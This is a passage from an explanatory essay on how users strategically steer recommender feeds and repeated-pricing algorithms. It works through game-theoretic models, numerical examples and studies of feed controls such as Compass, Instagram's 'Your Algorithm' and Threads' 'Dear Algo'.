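Users in the model also don't remember what they have already consumed. Under the example's policy, one minority item is enough to get minority content recommended, so a user who remembered watching one could watch mainstream content from then on without losing those recommendations.

Data from TikTok suggest that recommendations keep changing. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) analysed donated viewing histories covering 2.65 million videos, sorted into 100 groups by content. On a typical day, users spent about half of their viewing time on five groups, but about four of those five were different the next day. Over roughly six months, a typical user's top five groups took up only 21% of their viewing time. The videos TikTok recommended also became less popular on average,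 which Masood and colleagues interpret as a sign of closer tailoring to each user.

The same study found that the 10 videos after a "like" resembled the liked video less than the 10 before it, and the same was true over 50 and 100 videos. This counts against the belief that a like immediately brings more of the same. Likes may still have an effect, because people tend to like videos during a run of similar ones, and nobody knows what TikTok would have shown them without the like.

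Continued learning also has a drawback for people who steer. In the model, a minority member gives up mainstream content only during the cold start. If the system also treats every later view as evidence, they may have to keep avoiding that content for as long as they use the system. Fedorova and colleagues identify another reason a minority might not want to be sincere, which is that truthful feedback serves the majority well and the minority badly if a recommender has limited capacity to represent different tastes.

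## Why feedback misleads once the system changes, and what to ask for instead

A recommender that can describe its users in only a few ways will get some of them wrong even if they click honestly. Those users have a reason to steer, and the recommender may earn more when they do. The trouble comes later, when engineers use the resulting data to predict what would happen under a different algorithm. In their 2023 paper, Cen and colleagues build a model that contains both effects. (Their music-player experiment was a test of this model.)

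### A repeated game with no deadline

The platform first commits to a finite list of user models and an algorithm that turns its beliefs about the user into recommendations. Each model gives the probability of every response to every item. The user, who knows the models and the algorithm, then picks a fixed rule for responding to items. In each round, the platform recommends an item, the user responds, both receive a payoff, and the platform updates the probabilities of its user models by Bayes' rule.

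The user's rule may match none of the models. The platform then can't learn the true rule by updating its beliefs, but it often settles on the model that fits best. However, its beliefs determine what it shows, which in turn affects which model fits best. Cen and colleagues handle this with a globally stable set, a group of models that ends up with all the probability whatever the platform's initial beliefs, provided those beliefs gave every model some chance. To find one, they remove any model that predicts the user's responses worse than another model does, whatever the platform currently believes. They repeat this with the remaining models, and in many cases only one is left.

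A planning user works out which models would survive under each possible rule, then chooses the rule with the best long-run payoff. If several models would survive under a rule, the user assumes the worst payoff among them. A model of this user can also subtract a penalty for the effort of departing from sincere behaviour.

Because only the long run counts for these users, a platform can't stop them from steering by waiting a month before it uses new clicks; the feed ends up the same either way. In models where users discount later rewards, such as the cold-start model of Haupt and colleagues, a long enough delay would stop the steering. The cat-video user gives up a reward of 1 now to gain 3 later, so skipping is no longer worthwhile once the delay makes later rewards count for less than a third as much as immediate ones.

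Cen and colleagues argue that people think about how a platform uses their data but not much about when. That seems right for standing habits, such as never clicking on celebrity gossip. But they assume in their model that delay doesn't matter, and nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

### A hundred films

In their main example, with numbers added, a platform has 50 horror films and 50 comedies, and three user models: someone who clicks only on horror, someone who clicks only on comedies, and someone who clicks on everything. Each model predicts clicks on 80% of the films in the categories that person likes. The platform earns 1 per click. It recommends films in proportion to their estimated probability of a click, apart from a small share that it picks at random. The user gains 1 by clicking on a film they like and loses 1 by clicking on one they don't.

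One user likes 40 of the horror films and 5 of the comedies. Leaving aside the random recommendations, they can expect the following:

| What the user clicks on | What the platform concludes | Share of the feed the user likes |
|---|---|---|
| Every film they like | Likes everything | 45% |
| Only the horror films they like | Likes horror | 80% |
| Only the comedies they like | Likes comedies | 10% |

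A sincere user eventually clicks on a comedy, which rules out the horror model, and on a horror film, which rules out the comedy model. Only the "likes everything" model is left. If the user instead ignores every comedy, each ignored comedy is five times as likely under the horror model (100%) as under the "likes everything" model (20%), so three of them shift the odds toward the horror model by a factor of 125. The ten horror films that the user skips don't affect the odds, because those skips are equally likely under both models.

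The user gives up little by steering. Once the platform settles on horror, comedies appear only among the random recommendations, so the user rarely has to pass up one they like. Steering benefits this user unless the platform picks at least seven in eight recommendations at random. Cen and colleagues prove that steering benefits any user who likes some films in both categories but a larger share of one, as long as few enough recommendations are random. Someone who likes only horror has no reason to steer.

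The platform also does better, since it gets clicks on 80% of its recommendations instead of 45%. In this example, the user's steering can never hurt the platform, because the user steers only to see more films worth clicking on, and each of those clicks earns the platform money. Cen and colleagues prove the same for any platform whose payoff is identical to the user's.

The example depends on treating a single click on a comedy as proof that the user isn't a horror fan. Suppose the horror and comedy models each allowed a 1% chance of a click outside their category. This user clicks on 10% of comedies, which fits the horror model much better than the everything model. A sincere user would then get mostly horror, would like about 79% of the feed, and would have no reason to steer. A recommender that allows for such exceptions avoids this error, though it can still misclassify users in less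 obvious ways.

### Predicting clicks under a new algorithm

The steering user's record shows that they never click on comedies. As long as the algorithm stays the same, the record is accurate and the platform correctly predicts its own click rate. But the record is a misleading guide to what the user would do if the algorithm changed.

Suppose the platform decides to recommend violent or crude films a hundred times less often. All 40 horror films that the user likes happen to be violent, and all 45 comedies they dislike are crude. The platform's horror model makes no distinction between horror films, so it predicts that the user will still click on about 80% of recommendations. But the user now has different options:

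| What the user clicks on | Share they like, old algorithm | Share they like, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Every film they like | 45% | 34% |
| Only the horror films they like | 80% | 4% |
| Only the comedies they like | 10% | 92% |

The user therefore switches to clicking only on comedies, and the platform gets clicks on 92% of recommendations. Cen and colleagues construct a similar case in which the platform predicts that a change will lower its payoff, so if it trusted its data it would reject the change, even though the change would raise its payoff.

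Part of this error comes from the crude user models, not from steering. To isolate the effect of steering, Cen and colleagues consider a platform with enough models to closely approximate any possible user behaviour. If users are sincere and the algorithm responds smoothly to changes in belief, the platform's predictions for a new algorithm can be arbitrarily accurate. But if users plan, an arbitrarily small change to the algorithm can make the prediction nearly as wrong as possible. This is because a user may be almost indifferent between two rules, such as clicking only on horror and clicking only on comedies. A slight change can then make them switch rules, which changes all their clicks at once.

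These proofs show that at least one combination of user and change will produce a large error, but not that most do. A platform can also try a new algorithm on some of its users instead of predicting their behaviour from old data. The trial would have to last long enough for those users to notice the difference and adjust.

### How better user models can backfire

Adding user models can lower the platform's payoff when users plan, although it normally helps a learner or at least does no harm. Suppose a different user likes 25 of the horror films and one comedy, and the platform's three models now predict clicks on 99% of the films in a category the person likes. This user gets a mixed feed and likes 26% of it if they click sincerely, but gets a horror feed and likes 50% of it if they click only on horror.

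Engineers then add a fourth model, for a user who clicks on half of everything. On a horror feed, this model predicts the steering user's clicks exactly, whereas the horror model predicted nearly twice as many. The platform adopts the new model and goes back to recommending as many comedies as horror films. To keep the horror feed, the user would have to click on at least 43 of the 50 horror films, including 18 that they dislike. Their net payoff would be 0.14 per recommendation, compared with 0.26 for clicking sincerely, so they stop steering, and the platform's click rate falls from 50% to 26%.

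The new model fits the clicks better but leads to worse recommendations. If the model had matched the user's real tastes, the user would have had no reason to steer. Engineers who see only the clicks can't easily tell which kind of model they have added.

### Looking for signals that people don't control

As in the earlier Facebook example, a platform whose users ration their likes can instead track how much time they spend on content, until they learn to manage that too. It can then look for another signal, but each signal stays informative only while users don't know about it or find it too tiring to manage.

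Winning this race wouldn't necessarily help the platform. If it found a signal that nobody could control, the first film user would be left with a feed they like only 45% of, and the platform would lose the extra clicks that steering had brought it. In documentation quoted by Kaplan and colleagues, TikTok tells people that the best way to curate their feed is simply to use and enjoy the app. Following that advice would nearly halve the number of good recommendations the film user gets.

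### When sincerity pays

Cen and colleagues propose that platforms instead make sincere feedback worth giving. They call a platform κ-trustworthy for a user if

$$U_\infty(\text{planned}) \le U_\infty(\text{sincere}) \quad \text{and} \quad U_\infty(\text{sincere}) \ge \kappa$$

where $U_\infty$ is the user's long-run payoff per recommendation when they follow their best plan or respond sincerely. So the user gains nothing by steering, and gets at least κ without it. The second condition excludes a platform that shows only videos everyone dislikes. Nobody would have a reason to steer that platform, but nobody would have a reason to use it either.

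The film platform with three rigid models isn't trustworthy for the first user at any κ, because steering raises their payoff from 0.45 to 0.80. The version that allows for exceptions is trustworthy for that user up to a κ of about 0.79. Both versions are trustworthy for someone who likes only horror, so the same system can be trustworthy for one user but not for another.

Cen and colleagues deliberately leave out users' beliefs about the platform. This is a serious gap if the aim is reliable data, because people steer according to them, as the music-player experiment showed. A platform could meet both conditions and still receive misleading feedback until its users learned that they could stop steering.

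The paper gives three reasons why a user might steer:

- None of the platform's models fits them.
- Their wishes change in ways the platform can't observe. Someone who alternates between junk and serious videos on YouTube might keep two accounts, for example.
- The algorithm overreacts, and one click brings a flood of similar items.

A planning-aware learner could in principle correct for all of these by working out what the user wants. Cen and colleagues doubt this is practical on a large social platform, where people differ widely and the number of possible feeds is enormous. They suggest offering several algorithms and giving people a direct way to say what is wrong.

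### Several feeds to choose from

A person who can switch between feeds doesn't need the platform to guess their mood. Cen and colleagues argue that having several feeds guarantees users a long-run payoff at least as high as having one. This is true if what people do in one feed doesn't affect the others.

But users who have a choice may still do better by steering than by being sincere. If the film platform added a feed of randomly chosen films, the first user would like 45% of the films in either feed if they clicked sincerely, and could still get 80% by steering. A horror feed would solve the problem, because this user could open it and then click on whatever they liked. The platform would also have to avoid inferring too much from which feed people open, or people would have a reason to choose feeds strategically too.

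Large platforms already offer some choice. Meta's *User Control* lists tabs for friends' posts and custom feeds on Threads, its text-based app. But building a feed takes effort, and *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of people do so on platforms that allow it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people change or opt out of personalised recommendations. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines how auditors checked compliance. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, while Meta's confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach. Neither check shows whether people find the options or like the results. *Beyond the Checkbox* criticises the audits for overlooking how people experience these controls.

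### Asking people in words

A direct channel reduces steering only if it takes little effort to use and the platform acts on what people tell it. Language models have made such a channel easier to use, because people can now describe what they want in a sentence.

Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" in the United States in December 2025. Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025) reports that it shows people a summary of their top interests and lets them type in topics for Reels, their feed of short videos. A month later it reached all English-language users, with a separate field for topics they want to see less of, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. In June 2026 Instagram extended it to the main feed.

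Users can't use the control to ask for fewer ads. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, points out that they also can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Later that month, Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, reported that new tests still didn't address some of users' biggest requests. So someone who wants to see more posts from friends must use a separate tab or keep steering with likes and watching time.

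Threads took a different approach in February 2026. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that people write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and saying what they want more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days. The time limit suits passing moods, since a horror fan can ask for comedies over a weekend without changing their feed for good. Meta doesn't say whether viewing during those days affects the feed afterwards. If it does, users still have a reason to be careful about what they watch.

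There seems to be no independent evaluation of either feature, so it isn't clear how closely the feeds follow the requests, or for how long. The audit of TikTok by Kaplan and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, because in some runs marking videos "Not interested" stopped working once the account watched videos on the topic again.

If a system kept requests separate from viewing data, someone who can't resist gambling clips could watch one without cancelling their request for fewer. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a log of each user's instructions, which the user could edit later, or strengthen or weaken if the algorithm overreacted. People often can't take back a click like this, and being able to correct a request later makes it less risky to be honest at the start.

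### Software that steers for the user

Barua and colleagues built Compass, a browser extension that turns stated wishes into feedback. Users of YouTube Shorts tell Compass what they want to see more of or avoid. If fewer than 6% of the videos in their feed over 48 hours match a topic they want, Compass searches for such videos, then watches and likes some of them in a background tab. It also inserts matching videos directly into the feed and removes unwanted ones. In effect, Compass is a planning user, so the person can watch whatever they like.

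In a 10-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version with a separate settings page and a button for realigning the feed. Wanted topics made up 49% of the feeds in the Compass group and 20% in the button group. People in the button group pressed the button less than twice each on average, even though their feeds matched their wishes less well, and one forgot that the system existed. The seven of them revised their stated preferences once in total. Compass prompted its users while they scrolled, and they averaged 11.5 revisions each.

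The study was small and recruited participants through personal contacts and word of mouth. Compass also inserted 107 videos itself, so not all of the difference came from YouTube's response to the simulated feedback. There was no significant difference for topics people wanted to avoid. Still, the results suggest that even a control that works will do little if people have to remember to use it.

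YouTube has an extreme version of the problem with the film user's record. Its data now include views and likes that no person gave, so engineers who used them to predict the effect of a new algorithm would be predicting how Compass behaves. People would have less reason to use such software if a platform accepted the same requests directly.

### Helping people work out what they want

Asking for preferences in words doesn't help much if people can't describe them. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the articulation gap. They asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and what makes a post good. The other half wrote a second description using a list of things to consider. The system built a feed from each description, using up to 20,000 posts from the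 social network Bluesky, and participants rated the top 20 posts in both of their feeds.

| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| After written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People who had the interview liked 56% of the posts in the resulting feed, up from 50% in their first one, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. The questions often reminded them of something they had forgotten to mention. One person had asked for sports news and got mostly soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the person named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, and liked the second feed much more.

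More detail also made some feeds worse. Some people found their feed repetitive, and one person who wanted Star Wars posts got fewer of them after adding other preferences, because few posts met every condition. The improvement might be partly due to people favouring the feed they had worked harder on, if they could tell which it was.

The results show that an interview improves stated preferences. They don't show whether stated preferences work better than clicks, because every feed in the study came from a written description. Participants also rated the feeds only once, right after making them, so it isn't clear whether they would still have liked them a week later.

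### Can people steer with words?

If a platform doesn't follow requests literally, users can choose them strategically, just as they can with clicks. Suppose the platform gives equal weight to a person's request and their viewing history. If cooking videos make up 10% of someone's history and they want 30%, they have to ask for 50%. A platform that took 50% as their true wish would overestimate their interest in cooking. People can state their wishes honestly if the platform does what they ask and lets them correct the result. The same condition makes sincere clicking worthwhile.

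Other people can also affect what someone asks for. "Dear Algo" requests are public, so a person may not want to ask for fewer posts about dieting or gambling, or may ask for something because of how the request looks to others. Others can repost a request to apply it to their own feeds, which gives people a reason to write requests for an audience.

The system can influence the answers too. Popowski and colleagues found that participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them, and answered questions they had no strong feelings about. Participants who were interviewed also rated posts in their original feed lower than participants who weren't, perhaps because the interview made them think harder about what they wanted. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people partly form their preferences while answering, and recommend that systems treat suggestions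 as provisional and let people mark an answer as tentative.

Instagram's list of interests has a related problem because it starts with topics Meta's AI has inferred from recent activity. Someone who has avoided clicking on comedies to keep them from taking over their feed probably won't find comedies on the list, and will have to remember to add them.

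## When the system wants something different from the user

Honest feedback is safe for users when the system uses what it learns to serve them. But a shop that finds out how much a customer would pay can charge them more. A feed that earns money from viewing time may correctly identify the videos someone regrets watching, and still show them because they hold that person's attention longest. A better estimate of what a user wants can therefore leave them worse off, so improving the estimate doesn't remove the user's reason to steer the system.

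### A buyer who refuses a good offer

Suppose a shop sells the same item twice to a customer who values it at 0.8 each time. It starts at a price of 0.5 and takes the response at face value. After a purchase it raises the price to 0.75, and after a refusal it lowers it to 0.25. The customer's surplus is the value minus the price:

| First response | Surplus now | Surplus next time |
|---|---|---|
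| Buy | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.55 |

If the customer weights the second period by w, refusing is better when 0.55w > 0.30 + 0.05w, which means w > 0.6. If both periods count equally, every customer who values the item at less than 1 should refuse. The shop then learns almost nothing from a refusal and cuts its price for customers who were willing to pay 0.5.

*Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) calls this strategic demand reduction and relates it to the ratchet effect, which economists studied in regulated firms in the 1980s. A regulator who tightens a firm's targets after a good year gives the firm a reason to hold back. Similarly, a customer who expects the seller to raise the price after a purchase at 0.5 has a reason not to buy.

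The shop's difficulty is that it can't promise to forget. Suppose customers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both periods count equally, and the shop always picks the most profitable price given what it has learned. Its best results are as follows:

| Customers and shop | First price | Price after a purchase | Price after a refusal | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere customers | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
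| Planning customers | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Either kind, with a binding promise to keep one price | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Learning helps the shop if customers are sincere. If they plan, it would earn more by committing to ignore everything it learns.

Patel and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of value distributions, having a few sincere customers among the planners lowers the shop's revenue. In this example, revenue falls from 0.45 to 0.44 if 30% of customers are sincere. Because a refusal might now come from a sincere customer, it is a more believable sign of a low value, so planners refuse more often. Once more than about 37% of customers are sincere, the shop does better by setting its prices for them, starting high and coming down.

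Over a long relationship the effect reverses. Earlier work found an equilibrium in which patient buyers who plan ahead never reveal a willingness to pay. If some buyers might value the item at nothing, the shop ends up giving it away every day. Patel and colleagues show that this can't be an equilibrium outcome when some buyers are sincere. In a natural family of other equilibria, the shop earns at least a fixed fraction of what it could earn with full commitment, even if sincere buyers are very rare.

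A weaker promise can also help. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) finds that a seller earns significantly more if it can commit not to raise the price after a purchase. The benefit seems to require more than two periods, since this promise leaves revenue at exactly 0.45 in the two-period example above.

### Measuring what the seller loses

Online advertising is the main application of this theory. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) considers a website that may sell space to the same advertiser thousands of times a day. Many of these auctions attract only one bidder, who buys the space at the site's minimum price or not at all.

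Engineers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, its shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight. This measure fails when users choose their feedback to steer the algorithm. Suppose an advertiser values each slot at 0.8 but refuses every price above 0.1 for 1,000 rounds. The algorithm soon learns to charge 0.1 and earns nearly 100. Its regret is close to zero, because no fixed price would have earned more from those responses.

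Amin and colleagues instead compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a sincere buyer. For a buyer with a fixed value v, this strategic regret over T rounds is

$$\text{Regret} = Tv - \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the price and $a_t$ is 1 if the buyer accepts and 0 otherwise. In the example it is about 700. The measure counts every saving by the buyer as a loss, so it shows how well a seller extracts money and says nothing about whether the outcome is fair or efficient.

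### Why the seller has to be more patient

How tempting it is to lie depends on the buyer's patience. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the buyer's effective horizon is

$$T_\gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}$$

With γ = 0.9, this is about 10 rounds, however long the seller stays in business. The seller in these models doesn't discount.

Amin and colleagues prove that for any pricing algorithm, some buyer causes the seller regret of at least $T_\gamma/12$. If the buyer is as patient as the seller, $T_\gamma$ equals the number of rounds, T, and the average loss per round never shrinks towards zero. The proof treats the whole sequence of prices as a single sale. A buyer who knows the algorithm can imitate a buyer with any other value from start to finish, so the buyer is in effect choosing from a menu of prices and quantities. No menu extracts nearly the full value from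 every possible buyer, and against a fully patient buyer, the seller does no better with repeated rounds than with a one-off menu.

Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are less patient than the sites they buy from. An advertiser wants to reach people who have just looked at its products, and an advertisement for a film is nearly worthless long after the release. The assumption of an impatient buyer is less convincing for someone who buys the same coffee every month and expects to continue.

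### How slow prices discourage lying

Given a less patient buyer, a seller can make lying unattractive by responding slowly. One of the algorithms in the 2013 paper, called Monotone, starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by β after each refusal. Once the buyer accepts, the price stays put. In a long game, the buyer accepts as soon as

$$p \le \frac{v(1-\gamma)}{1-\beta\gamma}$$

If the seller halves the price after each refusal, a buyer with v = 0.8 and γ = 0.9 turns down prices of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and accepts 0.125. If the seller cuts the price by only 1% each time, the same buyer accepts at about 0.73, because a further 1% off isn't worth waiting another round for the goods.

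Lowering the price slowly loses revenue when the buyer's value really is low. With cuts of 1%, even a sincere buyer who values the item at 0.5 refuses 69 times before the first sale. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, prove that every schedule that lowers the price until the first acceptance and then holds it has a total loss that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ for some buyer, even if that buyer is sincere. Smaller steps delay the first sale, but larger ones can take the price further below the buyer's value.

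Mohri and Muñoz Medina's alternative is to search quickly but make the buyer repeat a refusal. After a refusal, the seller offers the same price for r rounds before lowering it. In the original example, suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the price changes only once, to 0.75 after a purchase or to 0.25 after the repeated refusals. Buying is worth 0.30 now and 0.05 in every later round, or 0.75 in total. Refusing is worth 0.55 per round once the price falls, or $5.5 \times 0.9^r$ in total, which drops below 0.75 when r reaches 19. If γ = 0.5, two rounds are enough to make lying worth less than buying. For a fixed γ, the regret of their algorithm grows roughly as log T × log log T, far more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

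The seller can do better still by sometimes raising the price again after a refusal. An algorithm that Drutsa (2017) describes in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* may return to a price the buyer once refused and even go above it, so a refusal no longer guarantees low prices for good. Its regret over T rounds grows as log log T, the best possible rate even against sincere buyers. For a million rounds, log log T is only about 4 (with logarithms to base 2). Drutsa adds an algorithm that reaches the same rate without ever lowering a price, under mild conditions on the buyer's discounting. He also shows that if the seller doesn't know how many rounds there will be and never goes back above a price after moving below it, two price cuts are enough to make the regret proportional to T.

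All of this assumes that the buyer's value is fixed. When the value varies from slot to slot, Amin and colleagues have the seller alternate between trying every price for a while and charging whichever earned most. A buyer has no reason to lie while the seller is charging the chosen price, because those responses don't affect later prices. Lying during the trials can benefit the buyer, but a buyer who lies has to give up more purchases when the trials are longer. The seller therefore runs longer trials than it would need just to get accurate data.

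### A host who keeps refilling the bowl

A feed can work against its user even if the company behind it means well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the feed to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants more chips or hopes the host will move the bowl out of reach.

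Their model splits a person in two. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen, while "system 2" is deliberate and looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what the person really wants. After each item, system 1 carries on to the next with probability p, and otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave. An item is worth $\bar v$ to system 2 until it has had enough, and nothing afterwards. The chance of still wanting more after each item is q, and every item takes time worth W. If the person opens the app at all, the average session length and the average net benefit to system 2 are

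$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

With $\bar v = 2$ and W = 1, different kinds of content give the following results:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| As tempting as the user will tolerate | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

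A company that sees only session lengths can't tell the second row from the third. If it can change only how tempting the content is, and it takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users, it ends up in the last row, where the user gains nothing. If it then makes the content one step more tempting, system 2 stops opening the app, and sessions drop from eight items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

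In the model, a moderate amount of temptation makes the user better off when system 2 also values the tempting content more. The company has to know whether this is true of its content, and Kleinberg and colleagues propose that it combine a model like theirs with some data beyond ordinary engagement.

The person in this model has few ways to steer. They can stay away or leave when the impulse lapses, but the mix of content doesn't respond to them individually.

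### How a deliberate user can steer a tempting feed

Shirali applies the two-system model to a feed that does respond to the user. System 2 decides whether to engage with each item, and system 1 determines how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm maximises total engagement time and uses each decision to update its estimate of what kind of user it has. One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. If they start one of the singer's songs, they let the player keep going.

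Suppose this person spends an average of 10 minutes on each tempting item they engage with and 4 on each valued item, and that they always engage with valued items. If they engage with a fraction f of the tempting items, each tempting recommendation gives the platform an average of 10f minutes, against 4 for a valued one. Valued items give the platform more time only if 10f < 4, which means the person engages with less than 40% of tempting items. If they skip two in five, tempting recommendations still average 6 minutes, so the platform has no incentive to show fewer of them.

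The algorithm also has to learn what each user prefers. If enough users share this person's preferences, the platform would lose so much from refusals that it shows valued items first, and nobody has to refuse anything. Otherwise it shows tempting items first, and a user who wants something else must refuse one to reveal that preference.

Let a valued item be worth 1 to the user and a tempting one 0.8, and suppose that everyone else always accepts tempting items. One refusal then identifies the user. Accepting everything is worth 0.8/(1 − γ), where γ is the user's discount factor per item. Refusing the first item and receiving valued ones from then on is worth γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ > 0.8. In terms of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), the user has to look more than five items ahead. Shirali's general condition is

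$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r(b)}{r(b) - r(a)}$$

where r(b) is the reward from valued content and r(a) the reward from tempting content. If the tempting item were worth 0.95, the critical horizon would be 20 items, and if it were worth 0.5, only two. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting content is nearly as good. Each refusal then costs almost as much as a valued item would bring, while the improvement in later items is small.

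Over 1,000 items worth 0.8 instead of 1, the short-sighted user loses about 200, while the user who refused loses less than 1. Shirali proves more generally that when the feed opens with tempting items, users who look further ahead than the critical horizon lose a fixed amount however long they stay, while other users' losses keep growing.

### A button that shortens the horizon

The user in this example has to give up a whole item to show the platform what they want. The extra click that Shirali proposes identifies the user at once, whether or not they engage with the item. They no longer need to refuse every tempting item, but they still have to keep their engagement with such items below 40%, since otherwise the platform would know their wishes and have no reason to follow them.

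If the click costs c, the critical horizon becomes

$$\frac{r(b) - \left(r(a)\,\dfrac{\alpha(a)}{\alpha(b)} - c\right)}{r(b) - r(a)}$$

where α(a)/α(b) is the 40% threshold, the engagement time on valued items divided by the time on tempting ones. With c = 0.02, the horizon falls from 5 items to (1 − 0.32 + 0.02)/0.2 = 3.5.

The click is believable because people who like tempting content have no reason to press a button that takes it away. The word "costly" may mislead here, since the click doesn't need a cost to be believable. In this formula, a click with no cost would do slightly better, with a horizon of 3.4, and a cost of 0.32 would bring the horizon back to 5. The button helps because it separates telling the system something from giving something up. "Not interested" buttons could do the same, if people find them and platforms act on them.

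Shirali, Kleinberg and their colleagues describe the same kind of user but diagnose different problems. Kleinberg's company wants its users to be happy but misreads them, so it would change course if it learned what they wanted. Shirali's algorithm may already have an accurate estimate of what users want. In that case, better information doesn't help unless users also change what is profitable.

### How much a free answer can tell

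If the system could just ask, users wouldn't have to refuse anything. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't in itself leave the sender worse off, it commits nobody to anything and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such messages can convey when the sender and the receiver want different things. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. More information can get through when their preferences are closer.

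Suppose a video service asks people how many minutes of video to line up for the evening. Their ideal amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 60, and the service would always like to provide 3 minutes more than the person wants. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount provided and its own ideal. If the service believed exact answers and added 3, someone who wanted 30 minutes would say 27. The service would expect this and add 6, and the person would then subtract 6. These adjustments would keep growing, so the service couldn't rely on people to give exact answers.

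Broad categories can. The most informative equilibrium has three:

| The person's ideal | What the service provides |
|---|---|
| Under 32 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 32 to 52 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Over 52 minutes | 59 minutes |

Someone who wants 30 minutes might like to exaggerate slightly, but the categories are too wide to allow it. They can only choose between 19, 45 and 59, and 19 is the closest. If b is the gap between the two ideals as a share of the whole range, N categories are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. A gap of 1 minute allows at most five categories, and a gap of 6 minutes allows at most two. A gap of 15 minutes or more allows only one, so the answer carries no information.

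This suggests that if users suspect a system of favouring its own interests, a slider with 60 positions may give it no more information than three buttons would. The calculation is idealised, since real people often answer honestly even when a small lie would serve them better.

In the pricing case, a shop learns nothing by asking buyers what an item is worth to them, because whatever their value, they all prefer the answer that brings the lowest price. In a similar example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, an employer asks applicants whether they are good workers, and everyone says yes. Sobel and Crawford's model produces partial honesty only when different people want different outcomes.

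The tempting feed has the opposite problem. A worker's request for calm music is credible, since someone who wanted the singer wouldn't make it. But if the worker will listen to the singer for longer, playing the singer is still the most profitable response.

Users give something up when they fake feedback such as buying or watching, but not when they give a false answer. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, extends the theory to people who can both talk freely and send a second message that they lose something by falsifying. A buyer's refusal is this second kind of message. A seller who repeats a refused price can't stop a buyer from pretending to value the goods less, but can make the buyer go without them for 19 rounds to keep up the pretence.

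### Who commits first

The pricing papers and Shirali's feed model assume opposite orders of play. In the pricing papers, the seller announces its algorithm and the buyer responds, which Mohri and Muñoz Medina say matches practice on advertising exchanges. In Shirali's model, the users move first, on the grounds that a modern system has enough data on their behaviour to infer their habits.

Reversing the order in each case shows how much depends on it. Suppose both sides know all the values:

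| | The system commits first | The user commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Seller and a buyer with value 0.8 | The seller charges just under 0.8, and the buyer keeps almost nothing | The buyer never pays more than 0.1, the seller charges 0.1, and the buyer keeps 0.7 |
| Feed with 10-minute and 4-minute items | The feed shows tempting items whatever happens, gets 10 minutes each, and the user gets 0.8 | The user refuses tempting items, the feed gets 4 minutes each, and the user gets 1 |

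If the feed could commit to ignoring refusals, the user would have to choose between 0.8 and nothing, and would accept 0.8. Shirali's users can steer only because the platform can't make that commitment. The advertiser who held out for 0.1 also committed first, in effect, and the algorithm adapted to the advertiser's behavior.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the side that adapts more slowly leads. If spammers change their emails once a week and a filter retrains every few hours, the spammers should plan for the filter's reaction, not for the filter they see today. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a system that updates much faster than people adapt ends up at the equilibrium in which people lead, while a system that updates much more slowly ends up at the one in which it leads. In one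 standard prediction problem, where people change their features to get a higher score, both sides prefer that people lead. So a system may gain from updating quickly, even though this lets people lead.

On this argument, Shirali's order of play is plausible for feeds, which can adjust within minutes to habits that people keep for months. But a platform's estimate of a user may change with every click while its rule for using that estimate stays the same for years. The platform then follows the user when it updates the estimate but leads when it sets the rule, as in the earlier models where it publishes an algorithm that keeps learning.

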